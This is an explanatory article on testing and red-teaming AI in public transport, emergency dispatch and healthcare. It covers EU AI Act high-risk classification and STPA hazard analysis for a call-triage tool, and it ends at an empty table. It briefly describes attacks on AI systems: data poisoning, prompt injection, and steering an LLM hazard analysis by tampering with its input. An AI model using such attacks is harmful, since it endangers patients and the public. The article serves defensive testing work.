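# Safety testing and red-teaming of AI in public transport, disaster management and healthcare

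## Why AI failures in essential services call for stricter testing

Transport operators, emergency services and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to drive vehicles, sort calls, forecast floods and advise clinicians. Safety testing means finding out whether such a system could hurt someone, how often, and what the service would do if the system stopped working. Red-teaming is a structured form of safety testing in which people or software act as adversaries or difficult users to find ways a system fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. It follows the practice through Cold War simulations and computer security to a very large AI exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023.

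Critical infrastructure means the assets and services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Legal definitions are narrower and differ by country. Since 2001, US law has limited the term to systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The EU directive on the resilience of critical entities (EUR-Lex) defines infrastructure as critical if an essential service cannot run without it.

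The US and EU lists of sectors also differ. The US list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 entries, including emergency services, healthcare and public health, and transportation systems. The EU list includes public transport and health but has no separate sector for emergency services, so operators of emergency call centres in Europe should also check national law, which may go further than the directive.

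For a tester, the function a service performs matters more than the individual assets it uses. US officials first tried to list assets, and by 2006 their database held 77,069 of them, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered its subway stations individually. The Congressional Research Service describes a partial shift since then towards keeping functions going when some assets fail. The same shift helps in testing AI, because the ambulance has to reach the patient and the model is only one part of making that happen.

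### Four roles for AI

The American and Australian cyber security agencies lead a joint guide to AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, define AI as a system that uses inputs from machines and people to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Language models have made a further use common, the handling of information. That gives four roles, and each needs a different kind of test:

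- Acting directly: a driverless taxi steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel. Each action changes what happens next, so the tester has to watch whole journeys, including the safe stop at the end of a bad one.
- Recommending: a triage tool suggests how urgent an emergency call is, and a call-taker decides. The thing to test is the pair, since a good tool can still make a call-taker worse.
- Forecasting: a flood model estimates tomorrow's river level. Accuracy counts for little if the warning comes too late for an evacuation, so testers score lead time as well.
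- Handling information: a language model condenses a patient's record for a doctor. Testers look for facts that it left out and facts that it made up.

An AI system's role in practice often differs from its official one. A call-taker who accepts every rating the system suggests has in effect handed over the decision. A summary that omits a drug allergy affects the prescription, even though nobody bought the software to recommend anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. That advice is hard to follow unless someone traces where each output goes and who acts on it. How the outputs are used can also have legal effects, because the EU AI Act has a special category, the safety component, for parts whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

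### Why the stakes are higher

Signals, pumps and ordinary software in these services also have to be dependable, and engineers have methods for ensuring that they are. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reports two difficulties with AI that were raised at a 2024 workshop of infrastructure operators, officials and researchers. First, nobody can test every input that a newer model might receive, so it may fail unexpectedly however much it has been tested. Second, infrastructure rules tend to set yes-or-no requirements, while a model's outputs are probabilistic. A tester cannot certify that a triage tool "recognises cardiac arrest", but can only estimate how often it does so under stated conditions, with some uncertainty. Five features of essential services make the errors that remain after testing more serious.

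People cannot opt out of AI in essential services the way a shopper who dislikes a chatbot can go elsewhere. Someone reporting a fire has to use whatever system the emergency service has installed. Tests therefore have to cover everyone who might call, including people with strong accents, speech impairments or bad phone lines. Testers should report results for each group, because the average can be good even when the system serves one group badly. Current practice is weak here, since most testing of language models still takes place only in English, as Majumdar and colleagues note.

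AI failures in essential services can cause harm within minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that where AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy, how long the system takes to respond under load, how long staff take to notice a wrong output, and how long they take to act on it. If a fault becomes dangerous after 20 seconds and staff need 45 seconds to notice it and take over, their supervision does not protect against that fault. Crichton and colleagues point out that operators have few opportunities to take a service offline, so a test plan should also cover how to withdraw or replace the model while the service keeps running.

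One AI model may serve many sites, so a single flaw can cause errors at all of them. Suppose a triage model badly under-rates one call in 2,000. A centre that handles 500 calls a day would see the error about once every four days, and its staff might put each case down to bad luck. Across forty such centres, it would happen about ten times a day. Human call-takers also make mistakes, but different people make different ones, whereas a faulty software update can impair a model at every site at once. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a paper from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, advises identifying where disruption of an AI function can "scale disruptive impacts". For testing, this means pooling error reports across sites, so that patterns show up sooner, and trying each update at a few sites first. Results from one site still can't stand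 in for tests at the others, because operators configure equipment to their own needs. Crichton and colleagues warn that this can keep a model trained in one place from working in another, even on the same machines.

Services also depend on each other. MITRE singles out transportation, water, energy and communications as lifeline functions, whose loss spreads to other sectors, and CISA's *Emergency Services Sector* describes a service that depends on several others. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic signals. Testers have to cut off power, network access and map data, first one at a time and then together, and observe how the system responds. They should also check how the system affects the rest of the service. A triage tool that rates too many calls as urgent may look cautious in test results while it ties up every ambulance in the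 city.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need during an AI failure or an outage. This is expert judgement, and they do not quantify the risk. Services still need to test their fallback (what they do when the AI fails or someone switches it off) with this risk in mind. A successful test at launch, when every call-taker has years of unaided practice, is weak evidence that the fallback will work three years later with fewer staff, some of whom have never worked without the tool. The tests therefore have to include the people on the current rota, and managers have to repeat them.

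### Which activity settles which question

People use "testing" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence. The table shows how five of them apply to a tool that rates the urgency of emergency calls.

| Activity | Question to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Does the system meet its specification on known cases? | Run 5,000 past calls with agreed ratings and count the mismatches |
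| Red-teaming | How could it fail in ways that nobody planned for? | Testers whisper, argue, switch languages, or try to talk their way up the queue |
| Security testing | Can an outsider read, change or stop it? | Try to enter the network, alter the address data, or overload the phone lines |
| Validation | Does it do its job for real users in real conditions? | Run it silently at the centre that will use it, and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients |
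| Assurance | Does all the evidence together justify this use? | Write down the argument, with its gaps, for an independent reviewer to attack |

Red-team results are often misread as failure rates. Finding ten failures in a week of determined searching shows that those failures exist, but not how often ordinary callers will run into them, because the testers were looking for trouble. If the search finds nothing, that may only mean that the team was too small or lacked a nurse. Ordinary testing on a representative sample does give a failure rate, but only for the kinds of case in the sample, and red-teaming can find some of the failures that the sample misses.

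Sources disagree about how broad red-teaming should be. CISA and ASD's ACSC list it with offensive security assessments, as a regular search for vulnerabilities. Majumdar and colleagues consider this too narrow and object that current exercises concentrate on the model alone. They want red-teaming to cover the organisation and the users as well, and to begin before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The broader view fits essential services better because so many of the hazards above arise from handovers, dependencies and staffing. But the narrower usage is common, and a buyer who orders "red-teaming" without stating its scope may receive only a list of prompts that trick a language model, with no assessment of the dispatch desk.

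Official guidance on how these activities fit together is still being developed. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a concept note that sets out a plan by the US standards institute NIST for guidance on AI in all the infrastructure sectors. It lists rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification (checking a system against its specification) among the sectors' needs. It also mentions fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system in trouble loses performance gradually and alerts its supervisors. NIST has yet to write the profile itself, so operators cannot yet test their systems against it.

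### Accident and attack

An ambulance may go to the wrong street because the software misheard the name or because someone tampered with the map data, and the patient waits just as long either way. Engineers call protection against physical harm "safety" and protection of information and computer systems "security", and many organisations assign them to different departments. Crichton and colleagues found that operators struggled to distinguish the two for AI, and often to say who in the company was responsible for the risk. One participant called it a "hot potato". The EU directive avoids the problem by requiring national risk assessments to cover accidents, natural disasters and hostile acts together.

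Attacks need their own tests because the failure rate in ordinary use does not predict how often an attacker can cause a failure. A fault that appears once in a million ordinary calls hardly affects the accident rate, but an attacker who discovers the words that trigger it can produce it on every call. Attackers may also corrupt the data from which a model learns (data poisoning) or plant text that a language model then follows as an instruction (prompt injection). Crichton and colleagues add that attackers can use AI themselves, for example to map a network or write more convincing fraudulent emails, though they note that infrastructure already faced capable attackers without it.

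Testing safety and security separately can produce safeguards that work against each other. A security team may want the system to cut off callers whose input looks like an attack. In an emergency service, some of those callers will be drunk, terrified or speaking through a translation app. Somebody has to test whether the security measure could cause harm, which is unlikely to happen if the safety team never sees it.

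### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and meanwhile the people running the existing service keep making mistakes. Tired call-takers underestimate heart attacks, and human drivers kill people. If the AI would have done better, each week of delay also harms people, though no inquiry will identify them.

Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how many serious crashes a delay in deploying driverless taxis could allow. The robotaxi company reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas through June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. In an earlier analysis, when the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. At that rate, keeping the cars off the road for three more months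 would have meant about eleven more of these crashes.

These are the company's own figures, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. Waymo (2026) counts every crash, whoever caused it. The figures' limited scope is a greater concern. According to Quartz, analysts have noted that the data come from roads mapped in advance. The comparison is also with the average motorist, whereas a city automating a bus line would be replacing professional bus drivers, who may be much safer.

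Waymo can show the benefit because its cars have already driven the miles. Before a system is released, nobody knows whether it is better than the service it would replace, and the harm done by delay depends on that. A hypothetical example shows how the risk of releasing a worse system trades off against the risk of delaying a better one. A region takes 1,000 life-threatening calls a week, and its call-takers under-triage 40 of them, meaning they rate them as less urgent than they are. A new tool would probably cut this to 30, but there is a one-in-five chance that it does worse on local calls and under-triages 60. An eight-week trial on live calls, with staff ignoring the tool's output, would show which is true.

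Waiting for the trial leads to an average of 0.8 × 10 × 8 = 64 more under-triaged calls. Releasing the tool at once carries a 20% chance of 20 extra such calls a week until the fault is noticed. If that takes a year, the expected harm is 0.2 × 20 × 52 = 208 calls, so waiting is much safer. If good monitoring would expose the fault in four weeks, the expected harm is only 0.2 × 20 × 4 = 16 calls, and waiting does more harm than releasing the tool. Long testing before release is therefore most justified where errors stay hidden or staff cannot easily go back to the old way of working.

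Strict requirements are also harder for small providers to meet. Crichton and colleagues describe providers with little money, few technical staff and old equipment, and note that thorough testing can be prohibitively expensive, or even technically impossible, where AI controls physical systems. A test regime that only a large operator can afford may keep a useful tool away from the places with the weakest existing service. This is a good reason for operators to share test results and facilities, but not to skip the local check.

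An AI system should be compared with the service people get now, and neither should be expected to be perfect. CISA and ASD's ACSC would also compare it with an established technology that meets the same need with less complexity. These comparisons require a count of present errors. A hospital that does not know how often its staff miss sepsis cannot tell whether a tool that misses one case in ten would lead to more deaths or fewer.

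## Finding which legal requirements apply

How much testing the law requires depends on the country and on what the AI system is for. The EU has the most detailed rules. The main testing duties in its AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which are also subject to duties on risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it.

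The EU AI Act classifies individual uses as high-risk, not whole sectors, so a driverless bus, an emergency call sorter and a sepsis alarm can each come under a different clause. The fullest guide to these clauses is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

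The Commission's page presents the text as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Anyone classifying a system should look for that version first. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also changed the Act itself since May. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

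### A classification procedure

1. Confirm that the software is an AI system. It must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A dispatch rule that staff wrote by hand ("send the nearest free ambulance") does not qualify.
2. Write down the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a provider markets an assistant as suitable for almost anything, the purpose includes the high-risk uses that it could foreseeably serve. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the marketing promotes those uses.
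3. Check the product laws in Annex I. The system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale).
4. Check Annex III, a closed list of uses. Point 2 covers safety components in road traffic management, in digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, dispatch and emergency patient triage.
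5. If the system is high-risk only because of Annex III, check the four exemptions in Article 6(3).
6. Record the answer with its reasons, and repeat the exercise when the purpose or the surrounding safeguards change.

A deployer can become a provider without noticing. If a hospital buys a general chatbot and sets it to rank patients in the emergency department, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including testing. The European Parliament and Council now oblige the original supplier to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing, unless the supplier clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. A buyer with such plans should look for that clause before signing.

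### How each sector comes under the Act

Annex I covers trains and road vehicles. The European Commission's examples of safety components include a train system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions. They also include lane assistance, even if the maker sells it as a convenience, because a sudden wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash.

Products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and cableways, must meet the Act's own requirements. Section B lists the vehicle, railway and aviation laws, and hardly any of the Act applies directly to products under them. The EU is to add matching requirements to those laws later. The provider of a high-risk system in a driverless bus may therefore need to look in the vehicle approval rules for the tests the system must pass.

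Metros and trams may fall outside both Annex I and Annex III of the EU AI Act. The railway interoperability directive listed in Annex I excludes them, and Annex III mentions road traffic but not rail. An AI component in metro signalling could therefore fall outside the high-risk class unless another product law covers it. National rail safety law still applies, and is the place for a metro operator to start.

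Road traffic management comes under Annex III, point 2. The European Commission counts systems that monitor traffic and adjust the lights as safety components, along with systems that recognise heavy objects on weak bridges. It does not count software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering a change on the road.

Point 5(d) covers emergency response, including systems that evaluate or classify calls, dispatch crews or set the order of dispatch. It does not cover general disaster forecasting, so the Act's testing duties mostly do not apply to flood and wildfire models, which are probably the most familiar AI in disaster management.

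Healthcare software can qualify as high-risk by two routes. Section A of Annex I covers software that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment under medical device law. Point 5(d) covers emergency triage software that is not a medical device. The Commission's examples are a tool that ranks emergency department patients without any clinical assessment and a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is. Neither route covers appointment scheduling or estimating healing times to manage beds.

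The route also determines who checks the provider's work. For medical devices that need an outside assessment, the assessing body also checks the AI requirements. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently need outside assessment, so the provider of an emergency call classifier assesses its own system. An ambulance service buying one should read the test evidence closely, because perhaps no independent reviewer has done so.

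### What counts as a safety component

A system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. In July the European Parliament and Council clarified the first test, the safety-function test. They excluded systems that serve only non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

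The European Commission illustrates the failure test with gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save fuel is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though the system has no safety purpose. An AI system that learns a household's heating schedule is not a safety component, because its failure would only cause discomfort or waste money.

For infrastructure, the European Commission takes a narrower view. It would count a system only if it performs a safety function by directly protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting abnormal behaviour or triggering a safe stop. It therefore excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, while accepting that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. Recital 55 of the Act gives this view some support, since it describes these components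 as directly protecting infrastructure or people. But the Commission's view comes from a draft that predates the July text, under which a system counts if its failure would be dangerous, with no exception for infrastructure.

The Commission would also limit point 2 to systems for organisations that a Member State has identified as critical under the directive on the resilience of critical entities. The same traffic-light controller could then be high-risk in one city and not in the next, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same in both. A court might not accept this limit, because the AI Act refers only to the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether an essential service needs the asset. The limit does not affect point 5(d), which covers an ambulance dispatcher whether or not a Member State has identified it as critical.

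Operators may have to keep their designation confidential. The Commission says that providers can build to the high-risk standard whether or not the operator is designated, and that a designated operator can require compliance in its tender without revealing its status. An operator without the designation can include the same requirement in its contract, and probably should if the system controls junctions.

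### Predictive maintenance and grid alarms

The European Commission's seemingly contradictory examples of predictive maintenance are consistent if the deciding factor is what else protects the public. The Commission lists detecting the need for maintenance or inspection as a safety function where neglect could directly lead to physical harm, yet it places predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines outside the high-risk class. In both excluded cases, other safeguards keep working without the AI, and the Commission wants assessors to take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. On this reading, a tool that adds alerts on top of yearly inspections would be outside the high-risk class, while a tool that decides which bridges get inspected at all would probably be a safety component.

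This is workable, but the legal class then depends on practices that can change after the purchase. Suppose a road authority inspects a bridge every year, adds an AI monitor, finds it reliable and extends the interval to five years to save money. The software is the same, but most of the inspections that backed it up are gone. A tester should ask for the current inspection schedule, check that the schedule does not depend on the AI, and get the operator to reclassify the system whenever a safeguard is cut.

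A related inconsistency is harder to explain. The Commission excludes the road maintenance tool partly because the infrastructure can function without it. But it includes the detector of heavy objects on bridges, which it compares to an emergency button, even though it notes that bridge management does not need the detector. The bridge example fits the Act better, because Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

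Hospitals and traffic signals depend on the electricity grid, and their control rooms use similar alarms, so the grid examples matter beyond the energy sector. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies during grid operation to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. One that detects anomalies and warns the control centre of an impending outage is not, on the grounds that it is one precaution among several and only gives the operator more options. The Commission also excludes anomaly analysis used for later improvements, which makes sense because nobody acts on it in real time. But an operator may switch loads within minutes of an outage warning, so it is hard to see how the warning differs from support for a decision on load distribution.

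The European Commission argues that a wrong warning creates no outage. That covers false alarms but not missed ones, although the Commission counts false negatives as failures in its chapter on products. If control-room staff treat silence as an all-clear, a missed warning is more dangerous than a false one. So the contradiction in the grid examples is real, at least for live alarms. Until the final guidelines resolve it, the cautious choice is to treat any alarm that staff rely on during live operation as high-risk. A provider who decides otherwise should be able to name the independent safeguard that would catch what the alarm misses.

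### Calls, wildfires and the human in the loop

The paired examples in the draft show how small a difference in function can change the class.

| System | Position in the draft | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that listens to an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening condition | High-risk | It helps to classify the call by severity |
| Tool that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords | Outside | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
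| Wildfire model that triggers dispatch or recommends how to allocate crews | High-risk | It helps to decide when or where crews go |
| General model of wildfire spread or flood-prone areas | Outside | It has no link to dispatch |
| Analysis of weather risks ahead of a probable emergency | Exempt under Article 6(3) | It prepares a decision that analysts and the commander make |

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In one example from the European Commission, software listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to life-threatening cases. The system is high-risk even though the call-taker alone decides what to do. The Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's intended purpose, which supervision does not change. The Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk.

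Human involvement matters for the exemptions in Article 6(3). A provider may exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment that others will make. The Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly. A tool can count as preparatory if it supplies general background, but not if it recommends what to do in a particular case.

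A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate things like people's health or behaviour. A tool that scores a patient's urgency from their records would probably count as profiling, so few triage tools can use the exemption. A provider that uses it must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database.

The high-risk and exempt wildfire systems are similar, since both help commanders place crews before a fire arrives. If the developer of the exempt weather tool adds a panel of suggested deployments, the tool probably loses its exemption. A release note may describe the panel as a minor new feature, so whoever approves updates needs to know which changes could end the exemption. Splitting the software into modules does not avoid the high-risk classification either. If the transcription tool's keywords feed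 another program that calculates urgency, the Commission treats the combination as one high-risk system.

A system outside the high-risk class can still be dangerous. A transcript that turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing" could kill someone, yet the Act's testing duties would not apply to the tool that wrote it. The Commission does count a real-time translation tool as high-risk when transport control centres use it to talk to drivers, because it contributes to safe operation. The classifications differ because point 2 is about safety, while point 5(d) is about evaluating calls and sending help. An emergency service should test its transcription tool as thoroughly as the hazards warrant, even though the Act does not require it.

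### What the law demands of testing

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release and, as appropriate, during development. The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, and must define them before testing begins.

Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan. It must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The listed attacks include data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err.

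Neither article sets a numerical threshold, and nothing else in the Act specifies an acceptable rate of under-triage or a minimum number of test cases. Harmonised standards (technical standards that give a legal presumption of compliance) should supply more detail, but they are late, and the European Parliament and Council cite the delay as one reason for postponing the rules.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models on the market, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce society-wide risks. If a dispatch centre's call assistant runs on such a model, that testing is useful background, but it does not show how the assistant handles a whispering caller or a false address.

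The Act does not expressly require the provider of a triage tool or traffic-control system to red-team it. In practice, Article 15 comes close, because it requires resilience to attack, which a provider would struggle to show if nobody had tried to attack the system. A buyer can reasonably ask for red-team results as evidence under Article 15, and should put the request in the contract because the law lets the provider choose the method.

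Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, a system that meets the law's essential requirements may also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus now repeats this rule in the AI Act itself. It does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy or robustness.

The European Parliament and Council also allowed more AI systems to be tested in real conditions before release. Until July, only the uses in Annex III were covered, but medical devices and other Section A products now are too. For trains, buses and other Section B products, a Member State first has to adopt its own framework, with a mandatory test plan that the provider and the authority agree on. The rules for a driverless bus trial may therefore differ between Member States.

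### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, which include emergency call classifiers and traffic-light controllers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for Annex I products, which include medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already in service before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city's ambulance service that installs a call classifier this year can therefore expect it to have to comply by August 2030, while the same product in a private hospital group might never have to. Whether and when older systems must comply will depend largely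 on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

Medical devices stay in Section A, so the AI Act's own requirements will apply to them, while machinery has moved to Section B. But the European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection and the Act's duties can be reduced. The duties that could be reduced include those in Articles 9 and 15, which cover testing. Device makers therefore cannot yet know which tests the Act will add to those medical device law already requires, and it is sensible for now to prepare for both.

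### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Vehicle and medical device regulators set binding rules for those products, but the cross-sector guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. NIST is planning a profile that would adapt its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. Sheh and Stanley's concept note of April 2026 contains no test requirements.

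The joint guide from CISA and its Australian counterpart is more usable today. It advises operators to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether AI suits the task, set up governance and assurance, and build in human oversight and fail-safe measures. This advice doesn't depend on a system's legal class, so an operator whose maintenance tool falls outside the EU's high-risk category can still use it to introduce the tool safely. But the guide is about computers that run physical equipment, so it is less useful to an emergency call centre than to a tram depot.

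South Korea has a binding law with broader categories. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain listed areas. The list includes healthcare, medical devices and the operation of transport, but does not name emergency call handling. Companies must check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Confirmation would remove some of the guesswork that providers face in the EU.

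The Korean duties include a risk management plan, human supervision, measures to protect users and, as far as technically possible, explanations of the system's results. The statute does not set test thresholds for high-impact systems or require anyone to red-team them. Its duties began almost two years before the EU's will start, though the Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

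## Turning possible harms into a test plan

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set their metrics and limits before testing, but it lets them choose the numbers. Engineers use hazard analysis to get from "this service must not harm people" to those numbers. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method that suits AI, because the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for systems whose software, equipment and staff all affect each other. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches it in four steps: naming the losses and hazards, drawing who controls what, finding the control actions that could be unsafe, and working out why they might happen.

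The region in the earlier example, whose call-takers under-triage 40 of 1,000 life-threatening calls a week, receives 20,000 calls a week in all. It wants to buy software that listens to each call and suggests a priority level of "immediate", "urgent" or "routine". If the software detects signs of a life-threatening condition, it also shows a red warning. The call-taker sets the level and a dispatcher assigns the ambulance. The figures are invented, but the product is realistic, since *DispatchMAS* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models classified calls by urgency.

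### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the service find unacceptable. Analysts list those people, ask what each values, and turn each value into a loss. For the call centre, three losses are enough: a patient dies or suffers avoidable injury, a crew member or road user is hurt during an emergency run, or private details from a call leak out. The list of people should include those who never speak to the software, such as a patient whose ambulance has gone to a false alarm.

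A hazard is a state of the service that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system and to be something its operators can control. "The microphone fails" is therefore a cause, and a flu epidemic is outside the operators' control. They also ban the word "unsafe" from the description, because it hides the condition that the analyst is supposed to specify. The call centre has three main hazards for patients:

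- Long wait: a patient with a life-threatening condition has no ambulance assigned 90 seconds after the call connects.
- No crew free: all the ambulances within reach are busy with minor cases when a life-threatening call comes in.
- No answer: a caller cannot reach a call-taker.

Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint, a requirement that prevents it. For example, every life-threatening call must have an ambulance within 90 seconds. A further constraint covers what must happen if the service breaks that rule, such as an automatic alert to the supervisor.

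Analysts can easily mistake a cause for a hazard. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists "Clinician relies too heavily" on the system as a hazard. By the handbook's rules this is a cause, and the hazard would be something like a patient on the wrong treatment. An analyst who starts from over-reliance tends to look for ways to reduce it and gives less attention to other causes of the wrong treatment.

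Language models can help widen the search for hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used one to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. It helped them find 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and they merged the hazards into 50. The hazard search cost under two dollars. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, so a person still has to group and discard many of them. The tools also need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to them and finds, among other problems, that someone who tampers with the system description can steer the analysis.

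### Who controls what

The next step is a diagram of control and feedback, which engineers usually draw with the highest authority at the top. The same information fits in a table.

| Who or what decides | Actions | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Centre management | Sets procedures, staffing and the warning threshold; approves updates | Missed cases, staff reports, patients' diagnoses |
| Dispatcher | Assigns and redirects ambulances | Urgency levels, crew positions |
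| Call-taker | Questions the caller; sets the urgency level | Caller's answers, the software's output, whether the software is working |
| Software | Suggests a level; shows or withdraws the red warning | Sound of the call, the call-taker's entries |

Software that only advises still belongs in the diagram, even if its supplier argues that it controls nothing. Leveson and Thomas point out that a control action need not be obeyed. For example, the diagram includes air traffic control's instructions even though pilots can disregard them. If an analyst draws an arrow in the wrong direction, they will usually still find the same problems when they look for causes.

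Drawing the diagram often reveals gaps in feedback. If hospitals never send diagnoses back to the call centre, its managers cannot tell which calls the software missed. A September 2025 report listed by MIT, on health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found seven recurring weaknesses, including unused or delayed feedback and clinical rules with no clear owner.

The diagram should also record what each decision-maker believes about the situation, because a wrong belief can lead to a dangerous action even when every part works. For example, a call-taker who sees no red warning may believe that the software has checked the call and found nothing, even if it lost the audio a minute earlier.

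The analyst has to know at which stage of the work the software will be used. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of specialist dispatchers who send critical care teams, describes three stages. Staff sift the list of calls, look more closely at the candidates, and then decide whether to send a team. Staff have very little information about each call at the sifting stage, so a tool that does well on full transcripts might have almost nothing to work with there.

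### Unsafe control actions and their causes

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing, it is given when it would do harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe action as a sentence with five parts: who acts, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. An example is "The software does not show the red warning while the caller describes a patient who has stopped breathing [long wait]." The context has to be the true situation, which may differ from what the software has detected or what the call-taker believes.

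This omission stays in the analysis even if an experienced call-taker would catch it, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the call-taker is new, tired or busy typing the address. They examine the call-taker's own actions in the same way, such as accepting "routine" after hearing that the patient is turning blue.

The analyst explains why an unsafe action might happen by working backwards to a loss scenario. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list only single causes, such as "data link lost". In a complete scenario for a warning withdrawn too soon, a caller says that her father isn't breathing, and the red warning appears. The data link drops for eight seconds. When it comes back, the software analyses only the new sound, in which she is spelling out a street name, so it finds no danger and removes the warning. The call-taker, who was typing, never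 saw it. The tester learns from this scenario when to cut the link, and the developer learns that the software should keep its earlier finding.

The analyst also has to consider warnings that the software sends correctly but that never reach the call-taker, perhaps because the screen has frozen. For security, the analyst needs to ask whether an attacker could cause the same scenarios, for example by flooding the network. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, meant to help reviewers find missing ones.

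The method needs some adaptation for trained models. *RL-STPA* (2026), which deals with control software that learns by trial and error, points out that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but have to be reinterpreted for a trained network. A model's failure to recognise words spoken in a particular accent, for example, can't be traced to a line of code. A scenario for a model is often a hypothesis about where it will do badly, which only a test can confirm. Hagiwara and colleagues limited their analysis to the interaction between clinician and software and left out data quality and algorithm failures. That boundary would be wrong for the call centre because it would exclude accents and noise.

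### From causes to tests

The table gives five unsafe control actions for the call software, each with one cause, a test and a pass criterion. A real plan would list several causes for each action.

| Unsafe control action and hazard | Cause | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
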